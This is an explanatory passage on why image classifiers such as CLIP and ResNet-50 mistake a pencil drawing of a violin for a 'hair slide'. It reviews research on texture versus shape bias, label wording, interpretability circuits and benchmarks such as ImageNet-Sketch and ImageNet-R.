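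ImageNet also has a class called "wig", whose photographs presumably show at least as much hair, so the hair-like strokes alone should raise the score for "wig" at least as much as for "hair slide". The violin itself might make the difference, since a small, glossy, elongated object lying across fine lines looks more like a clip in hair than like a wig. In that case the violin patches would support "hair slide" too. If each of them also added 1 to the sum for "hair slide" in the averaging example, that logit would rise to 1.85 and its probability against "violin" to 65.1%.

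One could distinguish these possibilities by measuring the "hair slide" and "wig" logits on three kinds of image: hair without a slide, plain pencil shading, and the same shading with another elongated object on it. If the hair hypothesis is right, the first two should raise the "hair slide" logit more than other textures do, and some sparse feature should be active on both. If the "hair slide" logit exceeds the "wig" logit only when the object is present, the error depends on the object and the strokes together.

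### Explanations that don't need the strokes

The outline alone could cause the error. A violin drawn small and without much detail is a long shape with a narrow waist, and a decorated hair slide can look much the same. If the model still answers "hair slide" when the strokes are replaced with a wood surface in the same outline, the error didn't depend on the strokes.

In CLIP, the class name may also contribute to the error. "Hair slide" is a compound noun, and its text vector might lie close to images of hair in general, or of playground slides. Dreyer and colleagues found many errors of this type by looking for images that didn't show a given class but scored about as high as images that did. They then flagged every sparse feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average on real images of the class, and reviewed the flagged features by hand. Their collection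 has 76 cases of ambiguous words, 78 of compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 of text in the image, and 57 of spurious features.

Problems with names outnumber spurious features by more than two to one. These figures count distinct cases rather than how often each kind of error occurs, and they come from a single version of CLIP. Even so, they make it risky to blame an error on the image before checking the label.

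One easy check is to reword the label. Dreyer and colleagues compared short class names with fuller ones and measured how well CLIP separated real images of a class from misleading ones, again with 1 as a perfect score. Fuller names improved the separation by 0.135 for ambiguous words and by 0.060 for compound nouns. For spurious features the change was −0.001, with a standard error of 0.011. If CLIP answers "violin" once "hair slide" is replaced with "a clip that holds hair in place", the original wording probably caused the error. If the answer stays wrong, a visual cause becomes more likely, though these results are averages and a single image may behave differently. Wording can't affect a classifier with a fixed linear layer, because each class is a row of weights learned from images.

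The token readings may also have misled the investigator, since a token labelled "pencil strokes" may describe the drawing accurately without affecting the answer. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) criticises earlier explanation methods for describing what is visible rather than what drives the prediction. Its method, TEXTER, first identifies the neurons that contributed to the prediction and amplifies the features they encode, then looks for matching texts in CLIP's vector space. An ordinary description of the drawing would mention both the violin and the pencil, whereas a TEXTER description should mention whatever raised the score for "hair slide". That description is still only a nearest text, so it needs to be checked with an ablation.

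A feature's strength doesn't show whether it caused an error. Dreyer and colleagues switched off CLIP's sparse features one at a time, strongest first, and measured how the similarity between the image and the correct class name changed. In the two larger models, they saw odd behaviour as soon as they switched off the strongest feature. They concluded that a highly active feature may contribute nothing to the output or even work against it. A feature for pencil strokes could therefore be the strongest one in a drawing and still have nothing to do with the error.

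### Information that is missing from the answer

Besides dilution and misplaced attention, the final comparison with the text vectors can also make CLIP miss a violin. The linear probes of Radford and colleagues were usually more accurate than CLIP's own answers. Both start from the network's finished summary of the image, so the weighting of the patches can't explain the difference. It must come from the last step, where the text vectors pick out the classes less well than the vectors that a probe learns from labelled examples. A violin could therefore still be easy to decode from the image's vector after pooling, but CLIP could misclassify it because the text vector for "violin" points in a slightly wrong direction.

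This gap probably overstates how much information about the object CLIP fails to use, because some of the probes' extra accuracy may come from spurious features. When Dreyer and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors, the classifiers relied more on such features than CLIP did when it compared images with class names.

Interventions inside the network give better evidence that the correct information was there and lost to something else. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for the connections between a vision transformer's components that are sufficient to recognise a class. For each image they use a second version in which the object has been cut out and the hole filled in to match the background. This removes the object without leaving an unnatural blank. They then give every component v the input

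$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big]$$

where x is the original image, x̃ the version without the object, and r_u the output of an earlier component u. The switch i_uv is 1 for connections they keep and 0 for the others, which transmit only what the network computes when the object is absent. Żukowska and colleagues test the connections one after another and drop those that make little difference to the logit of the correct class. What remains is a circuit, and it counts as faithful if the network classifies nearly as accurately with the circuit alone.

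For the violin drawing, x̃ would be the same sheet with shading in place of the violin. If a small circuit restored a high "violin" logit, the network would have a working path for violin evidence, and the wrong answer would have to come from another class having a higher logit. A faithful circuit doesn't show which class that is, since it includes only what is enough to recognise the violin.

Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to weaken a competitor. For each component in a circuit linked to an error, they estimated the direction v in which its output differs between the two kinds of image, and subtracted the part of the output that points that way:

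$$h' = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)\,v$$

Here h is the component's output for a patch, c measures how far h points along v, and α sets the strength of the correction. ReLU sets negative values of c to zero, so the method does not change outputs that point the opposite way. They report that the correction defends CLIP against misleading text in images and fixes misclassifications between easily confused classes.

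Such a correction is much better evidence that the network had registered the violin when there are many classes to choose from. With only two classes, suppressing one makes the network choose the other, even if it has no evidence for it. With 1,000 classes, "violin" can come first after "hair slide" is suppressed only if it had already outscored the other 998.

Vision-language models that answer in sentences have another stage where information can be lost. An image encoder, often trained in the same way as CLIP, turns the picture into tokens, and a language model processes these together with the question. Researchers can find where the loss occurs by training similar probes on the encoder's output and on the language model's internal vectors, and comparing the probes' results with the written answers. If the second probe does much worse than the first, the evidence of a violin was lost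 or became harder to decode between those two points. If both probes detect the violin and the answer is still wrong, the language model probably had the information but didn't use it.

The comparison is fair only if the probe's higher accuracy doesn't come from extra training. One way to check is to fine-tune the model on the same labelled examples and see whether the gap closes. Strict matching against the class name can also distort the comparison, because it counts "fiddle" and "string instrument" as errors even though neither answer means the model missed the violin.

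## How much do classifiers rely on texture rather than shape?

The violin example depends on the assumption that a surface pattern can outweigh evidence about the object itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) measured how often this happens in convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The test images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave that image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. Its next two answers, "indri" (a kind of lemur) and "black swan", weren't cats either.

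### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and knife. They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures showed fur or skin. Many man-made objects have no typical surface, so the "bottle" texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. All four networks they planned to test had classified every photograph correctly. A network that later failed to identify the cat in a combined image had therefore recognised the same cat in the original photograph.

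Geirhos and colleagues combined the two kinds of photograph using style transfer. This method uses a trained network to adjust an image until its features lie in the same places as in the object photograph, which preserves the outline. It also makes pairs of features occur together as often as in the texture photograph, regardless of where, which transfers the surface. They made 1,280 images, five for every combination of a shape category and a texture category, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

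Ten people saw each image for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing. They then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories. The result is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

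where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all convolutional, ranged from 42.9% for AlexNet through 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50 to 17.2% for VGG-16.

A larger ResNet trained on Open Images, another collection of photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of models trained on ImageNet. But ResNets can learn to rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with randomly replaced textures, and it reached a shape bias of 81%.

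### What the percentage leaves out

The formula drops every answer that matches neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the figures needed to see how much this matters. On the 1,200 images with a real conflict, their ResNet-50 named the shape's category 11.7% of the time and the texture's category 48.4% of the time:

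$$\frac{11.7}{11.7 + 48.4} = 19.5\%$$

That is about 140 images classified by shape, 581 by texture and 479 by neither. The network therefore followed texture for slightly less than half of the images, not the four in five that a shape bias of 19.5% might suggest, because the measure leaves out the 40% or so classified by neither. Some of those images may be hard to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction seemed hard for both people and networks.

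Shape bias can also rise when a network gets hardly any better at using shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to predict how far an image had been rotated, then trained a classifier on its features. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on class labels and tested in the same way. But the rotation-trained network's answers matched shape only slightly more often (14.2% compared with 13.5%) and matched texture much less often (29.8% compared with 48.2%). The other 56% matched neither cue. Its higher shape bias therefore came mostly from recognising texture less often.

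Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise the same objection with a starker example: a network that correctly identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. They also show that the score depends heavily on the list of permitted answers. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could answer with any of their classes, they identified the shape correctly in an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted list, the same networks identified 20% of shapes and 30% of textures in the same images. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

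People's measured preference for shape may partly reflect difficulty identifying the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures. Unclear textures probably aren't the whole explanation, because people still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shapes and name the textures.

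### Networks that see only small squares

One possible reason networks learn to follow texture is that local patterns are enough to do well on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this by building a network that uses only local patterns.

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet by replacing many of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, so each final feature vector depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. A linear layer turns each vector into class logits, and the network averages these over the whole image, so the arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result. The averaging example, in which pencil shading outweighed the violin, used the same arithmetic, but BagNet's squares overlap and are processed independently. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture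 of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet that classifies images using squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image's area, had the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about AlexNet's level. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel squares and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When they trained and tested both networks on a version of ImageNet in which every image had the style of a random painting, the 9-pixel BagNet scored 10.0% and the ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. So small areas of ImageNet photographs contain a lot of class information, but most of it is lost when the texture changes.

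Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that several ordinary networks also classify this way. They scrambled images with a texture-synthesis method that keeps local features but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise.

Another of their tests asks whether distant parts of an image affect the score independently. If a network simply adds up local evidence, masking several separate squares together should lower a logit by the sum of what each mask does alone:

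$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the logit, x the image and δ_i the change that masks square i. The equation holds exactly for a BagNet if the squares are far enough apart. For VGG-16 it held fairly well once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated from it more, so they combine evidence across larger distances and BagNets model them less well.

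Local evidence can also include the shapes of small parts. A square of 33 by 33 pixels can contain a whole beak or eye, and BagNets recognised flamingos mainly by their beaks and other animals partly by their eyes and legs. Other successes and errors came from something closer to surface pattern, such as a green blanket that resembled guacamole. The high accuracy of BagNets therefore shows that classifying ImageNet images rarely requires an object's global shape, but not how much of the local evidence is texture and how much is the shape of small parts.

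### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues found little support for the idea that convolution causes the reliance on texture because its filters cover only small neighbourhoods. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. They also tested a version of ResNet-50 with local attention in place of every convolution. Its shape bias on the conflict images was 20.2%, close to the ordinary version's 23.2%.

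How training images are cropped matters more. Standard training uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph, enlarged to full size. A crop from a cat's flank contains plenty of fur and none of the outline, but its label is still "cat". So for large central objects, cropping preserves texture more reliably than shape. Hermann and colleagues compared random crops with centre crops and found that centre crops led to a higher shape bias in all four networks they tried.

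Distorting colours, blurring images or adding noise has a similar effect, presumably because it makes surfaces a less reliable cue. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the "neither" column calculated by subtraction.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| Centre crops | 16.3% | 41.1% | 42.6% | 28.4% |
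| Random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| The same, with larger crops, more frequent distortion and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |

Unlike the network that learned from rotations, these networks did give more shape answers. The last one gave more than three times as many as the first, but the training that favoured shape also made it less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

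The labels are another possible cause. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and telling similarly shaped breeds apart requires attention to their coats. If this were the main reason, networks that learn without labels should rely much less on texture. Hermann and colleagues tested several training objectives that don't use labels and got mixed results. The rotation task raised the shape bias, as described above, but a task that teaches the network to match altered copies of the same image lowered it to 14.4%. SimCLR, a stronger method that also matches altered copies, reached 37.0%, while a network that learned from labels using the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to have mattered more than the objective. None of the objectives produced a network that followed shape more often than texture.

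Hermann and colleagues also tested whether networks that seem to ignore shape still represent it. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained linear probes to identify either the shape or the texture of the conflict images from the networks' internal vectors. Guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25% accuracy. Probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. Probes on the corresponding layer of ResNet-50 identified the shape with 66.2% accuracy and the texture with 80.9%. But a ResNet-50's own classifications matched the shape for fewer than one in five conflict images.

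This is the clearest measurement of the situation in the violin example, where information about shape is available late in the network but the answer follows the texture. As with any probe, the result doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found. In ResNet-50, the probes became less accurate at naming shapes after the network had averaged its vectors over all positions, while in AlexNet the decline came in the layers between the convolutions and the answer. Averaging discards the arrangement of features, so we would expect the loss in ResNet-50 if part of the shape information lay in their relative positions.

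### Removing a cue instead of contradicting it

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that setting two cues against each other shows which is more conspicuous, which may not be the cue a network depends on when it classifies normal photographs. So they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

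Burgert and colleagues chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories. They disrupted each object's overall shape by cutting the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of the object's parts. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the resulting images. The people chose from an alphabetical list of names because the researchers suspected that the outline icons in the original experiment had nudged people towards shape.

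The table shows the accuracy that remained as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
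| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The 6 by 6 column is the most important because its squares, each about 37 pixels wide, are large enough to preserve fur, weave and stripes. A network that relied on texture alone should therefore lose little accuracy when the squares are shuffled, but the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like this one depend mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of parts. This is consistent with BagNets picking out beaks and eyes.

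This result is in tension with BagNets, which classify most of ImageNet without using the arrangement of their squares, even though the largest of these are slightly smaller than the shuffled ones. ResNet-50 evidently works somewhat differently. Shuffling may also cause errors in other ways, since the cuts create new straight edges and can slice through parts that the network needs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations can add such artefacts, and that some of the modern networks may have an advantage because their training included similar alterations.

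A more serious problem is that the test removed more of the shape than of the texture. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a cat's shape adds 3 to the logit for "cat" and its fur adds 4, while the strongest rival class has a logit of 4.8. On the normal photograph, "cat" wins with 7. If a filter halves the contribution of the fur, "cat" still wins with 5. If shuffling removes four-fifths of the contribution of the shape, "cat" drops to 4.6 and loses. The test would then suggest that the network depends on shape, even though the fur adds more to the logit.

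If the cat instead has the skin of an elephant, and the skin adds as much to "elephant" as the fur did to "cat", the shape adds 3 to "cat" and the texture adds 4 to "elephant", so the network answers "elephant". One network can therefore produce both results. Which cue appears to matter more in a suppression test also depends on the strength of the filter, because removing four-fifths of the fur would leave "cat" with 3.8 and change that answer too.

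Both results can be right, because Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while Burgert and colleagues measured how well a network performs when one cue is weaker. The findings conflict only if "biased towards texture" means that a network makes little use of shape, and the evidence is against that reading. The experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is the closer comparison for a pencil drawing, which keeps an object's outline but replaces its surface texture rather than just smoothing it.

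However, the conflict images may exaggerate how often networks classify by texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so texture can contribute from many more places in the image than shape can. An earlier control by Geirhos and colleagues supports this point. They also filled the outline of one object with the texture of another and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced on these images. But they considered the images harder to interpret, because the filling did not separate shape and texture as cleanly.

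Kim and colleagues tried to fix the measure itself. They collected 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as "hourglass", and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as "brain coral". Each test image shows only one cue. In place of counting correct answers, they average the reciprocal of the correct class's rank, so a class in second place still earns a half:

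$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where r_i is the rank of the correct class for image i. They compute this separately for shape and texture, and a model's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, close to an even balance, whereas the original conflict images gave 0.77.

Measuring the sensitivities separately is an improvement, since it would have exposed the network that had only become less sensitive to texture. The preference score is harder to interpret. It compares hourglasses with brain corals, so it depends on how difficult the chosen categories are, and it can't show which cue would determine the classification when both are in the same image. Kim and colleagues also defend their benchmark partly by noting that its results match what they expected of each training method, which is weak support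 if those expectations are in question.

### Honeycombs in ordinary photographs

Images such as a cat with elephant skin are artificial, so researchers also want to know whether texture causes errors on unaltered pictures. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered pictures that networks misclassify with high confidence. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) show a group of these pictures that a ResNet-50 classifies as "honeycomb". The objects are unrelated to honeycombs and to each other, but their textures look extremely similar.

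To study this systematically, they first recorded how a network classifies pure textures. They used synthetic images of 56 kinds, such as "striped", "woven" and "honeycombed", and scored the link between texture i and class j as

$$\mathrm{TAV}_{ij} = P^{T}_{ij}\,(1 - H^{T}_{i})\;P^{O}_{ij}\,(1 - H^{O}_{j})$$

P^T is the share of images of texture i that the network assigns to class j, and P^O is the share of all predictions of class j that came from images of texture i. The H terms are entropies, which are high when the network spreads a texture's images over many classes, or when its predictions of a class come from many textures. The score is therefore high only when the texture and the class are linked exclusively to each other, as one would expect of stripes and "zebra". The network assigned more than 25,000 of the texture images to an object class with over 96% confidence, even though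 none of them showed an object.

Hoak and colleagues then assigned each real photograph the texture whose row of scores was most similar to the network's probabilities for that photograph. On normal ImageNet photographs, accuracy differed by up to 66% between images with their class's dominant texture and images with other textures. In ImageNet-A, more than 90% of the photographs had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. Hoak and colleagues take this as strong evidence that mismatched texture explains why these photographs fool the network.

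The argument is partly circular, because the method infers the texture from the network's own answer. If the network confidently classifies a photograph as "honeycomb", its probabilities will resemble the row for honeycombed textures, whatever caused the answer. Misclassified images will therefore almost inevitably appear to have the wrong texture, and correctly classified images will tend to appear to have the right one, so both results could arise even if texture had no influence.

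Hoak and colleagues compared the assigned textures with human judgement. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose the best of four textures, one of which was the method's choice. They agreed with the method over 90% of the time for textures such as "hairy" and "fluffy". For "cobwebbed" they agreed only 13% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The check used normal ImageNet photographs, not ImageNet-A, where the circularity matters most.

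The honeycomb pictures are still good evidence, because anyone can see the resemblance without consulting the network. They make texture a plausible cause of those errors, but confirming it would require changing the objects' surfaces, as in the violin example. Without that test, nobody knows what proportion of everyday errors texture causes.

### Transformers and models that use language

The early measurements all concern convolutional networks, and newer models follow shape more often. In 2023, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their very large vision transformer was closer to people in its use of shape and texture than any earlier model. Size, data and training probably explain more of the change than the design does, even though attention can connect distant parts of an image from the start. In the experiments of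 Burgert and colleagues, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with modern training had very similar profiles, and the difference between the two ways of training ResNet-50 was much larger. Hermann and colleagues also found that local attention made no real difference.

Training with text seems to make models rely more on shape. CLIP came closest to people in three of the four columns of the suppression test. In the fourth, greyscale, EfficientNet, a convolutional network, was slightly closer. Kim and colleagues found a statistically clear preference for shape in every version of OpenCLIP they tested, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, although the original conflict images showed this preference only occasionally. They also found it in DINOv2, which learns without any text, so training with text can't be the only way to produce it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026)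 reports a marked shift from texture to shape when language guides the training of an image encoder, measured on a small set of conflict images made for the purpose. Another approach is to train a classifier partly to generate images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models rely much more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do. It also finds that the balance varies considerably between categories of object, which a single average hides.

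Vision-language models fall between the older networks and people in shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a large selection of them on the conflict images. When the models chose from a list of 16 answers, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 and about 60% for a large version of CLIP. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so the figures do not cover the systems now in use.

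Many of these models use CLIP as their image encoder, so Gavrikov and colleagues could measure the language model's effect by classifying the same images with the encoders alone. Adding the language model changed the shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. They infer that the encoder's output contains both shape and texture cues and that the language model influences which one determines the answer.

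The models' answer probabilities support this. In the three models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, almost all the probability went to a single answer, either the shape or the texture. The other was usually not even the second most likely answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an openly available model, the top two answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. If a model confidently answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant texture, that is therefore poor evidence that it had no information about the cat.

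If both cues reach the language model, the wording of the question could influence which one it reports. Gavrikov and colleagues found that it does, to some extent. They asked models to identify the shape or the texture, and also had another language model search for more effective instructions. Across these prompts, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, while the share of answers that matched either cue changed little. Instructions moved the models towards texture more easily than towards shape. Instructions also have a limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shapes, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

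## Why do drawings bring such errors out?

A drawing differs from a photograph of the same object in several ways at once. It usually lacks colour and the texture of materials such as varnish, fur or woven cloth. It keeps some of the outline, often simplified, and tends to leave out the background. It also has its own texture, made of strokes, hatching and the grain of the paper.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites psychological work which found that people recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs. But a classifier that relies partly on texture can fail on a drawing of a violin for two reasons. The drawing lacks the texture that supported "violin", and its strokes may support another class.

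### Losing one texture and gaining another

A false cue can reduce accuracy much more than a missing one. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-50 that correctly classified about 92% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Accuracy fell to 87.7% when they converted the photographs to greyscale, which only removes the colour, and to 62.8% when they inverted the colours, which replaces them with wrong ones. Inversion also swaps light and dark, so the altered shading may explain some of the larger drop.

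To separate the two effects for texture, researchers can compare images that lie between a photograph and a pencil drawing.

| Image | What remains of the object | What the image adds |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Colour, texture, outline, inner parts | Nothing |
| Silhouette | Outline | A flat, uniform surface |
| Edge map (lines computed from the contrasts in a photograph) | Outline and inner edges, in their exact positions | Thin lines |
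| Line drawing | The contours that the artist chose, often simplified | Hand-drawn lines |
| Shaded drawing | The same contours, with light and dark areas | Lines, hatching, paper grain |

All of these images still have some texture, since even flat black is an unusual surface for a violin. A silhouette also hides the strings and the bridge, so a classifier could fail on it because of the missing parts or the missing wood texture. Edge maps show those parts, but they turn every boundary into a thin line. A classifier that recognises edge maps but fails on line drawings probably has trouble with the artist's simplifications or with the look of hand-drawn lines.

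The most direct way to test whether strokes mislead a model is to show it the same line drawing with and without hatching, because the contours stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a violin gives "violin" a logit of 12 and "hair slide" a logit of 2. The unshaded drawing gives 5 and 2.5, and the hatched one gives 5 and 5.5. Losing the colour and wood texture cuts the lead of "violin" from 10 to 2.5, and hatching then puts it 0.5 behind. The loss accounts for most of the change, but the model still classifies the unshaded drawing correctly. If the two effects add up, hatching laid over the photograph would leave "violin" ahead by 7, so neither change alone would cause the error.

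Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a lower "violin" logit for one image than for another means little if all the other logits are lower too. It is safer to subtract each image's average logit over all classes before comparing images.

### ImageNet-Sketch

The two best-known collections for testing ImageNet classifiers on drawings show how large these effects are together, but don't separate them. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, limited to black-and-white results. They took 100 results per class and removed by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. The finished set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so both "violin" and "hair slide" are possible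 answers.

AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, ranked the correct class first for 12.0% of the sketches and in its top five for 24.8%. Its top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is about 80%.

Wang and colleagues also looked at individual errors. AlexNet called a stethoscope a hook, a tricycle a safety pin, and an Afghan hound a mop, the last with 74% confidence. They suspect it matched local patterns: the curve of the stethoscope's tube, part of the tricycle's frame, and the hound's long fur. Only the mop is clearly a texture error. Hooks and safety pins look like thin, bent lines, and a drawing turns every edge into a thin line. Drawings may therefore make a model more likely to choose wiry objects, with or without shading. Such errors would come more from the added lines than from the missing surface detail.

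These cases are suggestive at best. The researchers selected them from 1,617 sketches that AlexNet got wrong and a model trained with their own method got right. On another 1,098 sketches, AlexNet was right and their model was wrong, including keyboards with missing keys that their model called crossword puzzles. Nobody altered the drawings to check what caused any of these answers.

### ImageNet-R and the missing answer

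ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions, is broader. Annotators for the original ImageNet were told to select only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues instead looked for renditions, searching mainly on Flickr with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid annotators selected the images that showed the right object, and graduate students checked the selection. The researchers also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. The collection has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

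A ResNet-50 got 92.1% of the ordinary photographs of these 200 classes right, but only 36.1% of the renditions. The renditions include plush toys and sculptures, which are solid objects with real but unusual surface materials, so ImageNet-R tests unfamiliar textures in general, not just drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues take the gap as evidence that networks rely on natural texture, partly because training on photographs restyled as artworks raised accuracy on renditions. But accuracy rose only to 41.5%, so either this training does little to reduce texture bias or much of the gap has other causes.

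ImageNet-R's 200 classes include "violin" but not "hair slide". Evaluations often restrict the model to the classes in the test set, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does for ImageNet-R. A model restricted this way cannot label a violin a hair slide, however strongly the strokes suggest one. Suppose a drawing of a violin is in both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and the model gives "hair slide" the highest logit of all 1,000 classes and "violin" the second highest. The model is then wrong on ImageNet-Sketch, which uses all 1,000 classes, but right on ImageNet-R.

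The restriction also removes many other wrong answers a model might give, including "hook", "safety pin", "mop" and "cello", which is probably the most natural confusion for a violin. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the classes partly so that any remaining mistake would be egregious. That suits a test of serious failures, but it also makes a good score on ImageNet-R weak evidence that a model is free of errors like the one in the violin example.

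These accuracies are for convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. They are useful for understanding how a classifier trained on photographs classifies drawings, but models trained on images from the wider web behave quite differently.

### People and models on the same sketches

A model's accuracy on sketches may be low partly because some sketches are hard for anyone to recognise. In *Evaluating machine comprehension of sketch meaning at different levels of abstraction*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) therefore compared 12 vision models with people on the same drawings. The researchers asked 5,563 people to draw objects from 128 categories, such as "lion" and "banjo", with a time limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. Participants saw a photograph as a reminder but were told to draw the general concept, without any background. They produced over 90,000 sketches.

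In another 1,709 sessions of an online study, people labelled a sample of 8,192 sketches. They chose from a menu of 1,854 object names and could give up to five labels if they were unsure. To get the models' answers, the researchers trained linear classifiers to name the sketches from the internal vectors in each model's last convolutional or attention layer.

In *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account with 17 models, the correct name made up 3.1% of people's labels for the 4-second sketches and 19.9% for the 32-second ones. These figures look low because extra guesses count against the total and the long menu includes many similar labels for, say, a hasty drawing of a lion. People's wrong labels were usually related to the right one, and more so for detailed sketches.

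Like people, the models did better on detailed sketches, and their wrong answers tended to be related to the right one. Among the 12 models of the first comparison, CLIP's accuracy across sketches tracked people's most closely, while MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolution nor attention, explained little of the variation. But even the best model in *SEVA* matched people much less closely than people matched one another in which sketches were recognisable, how varied the labels were, and how closely wrong labels related to the right one.

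The models were also uncertain about similar categories. This could reflect a shared weakness in how networks represent sketches, but it could equally come from the test itself, because all the linear classifiers were trained on the same sketches.

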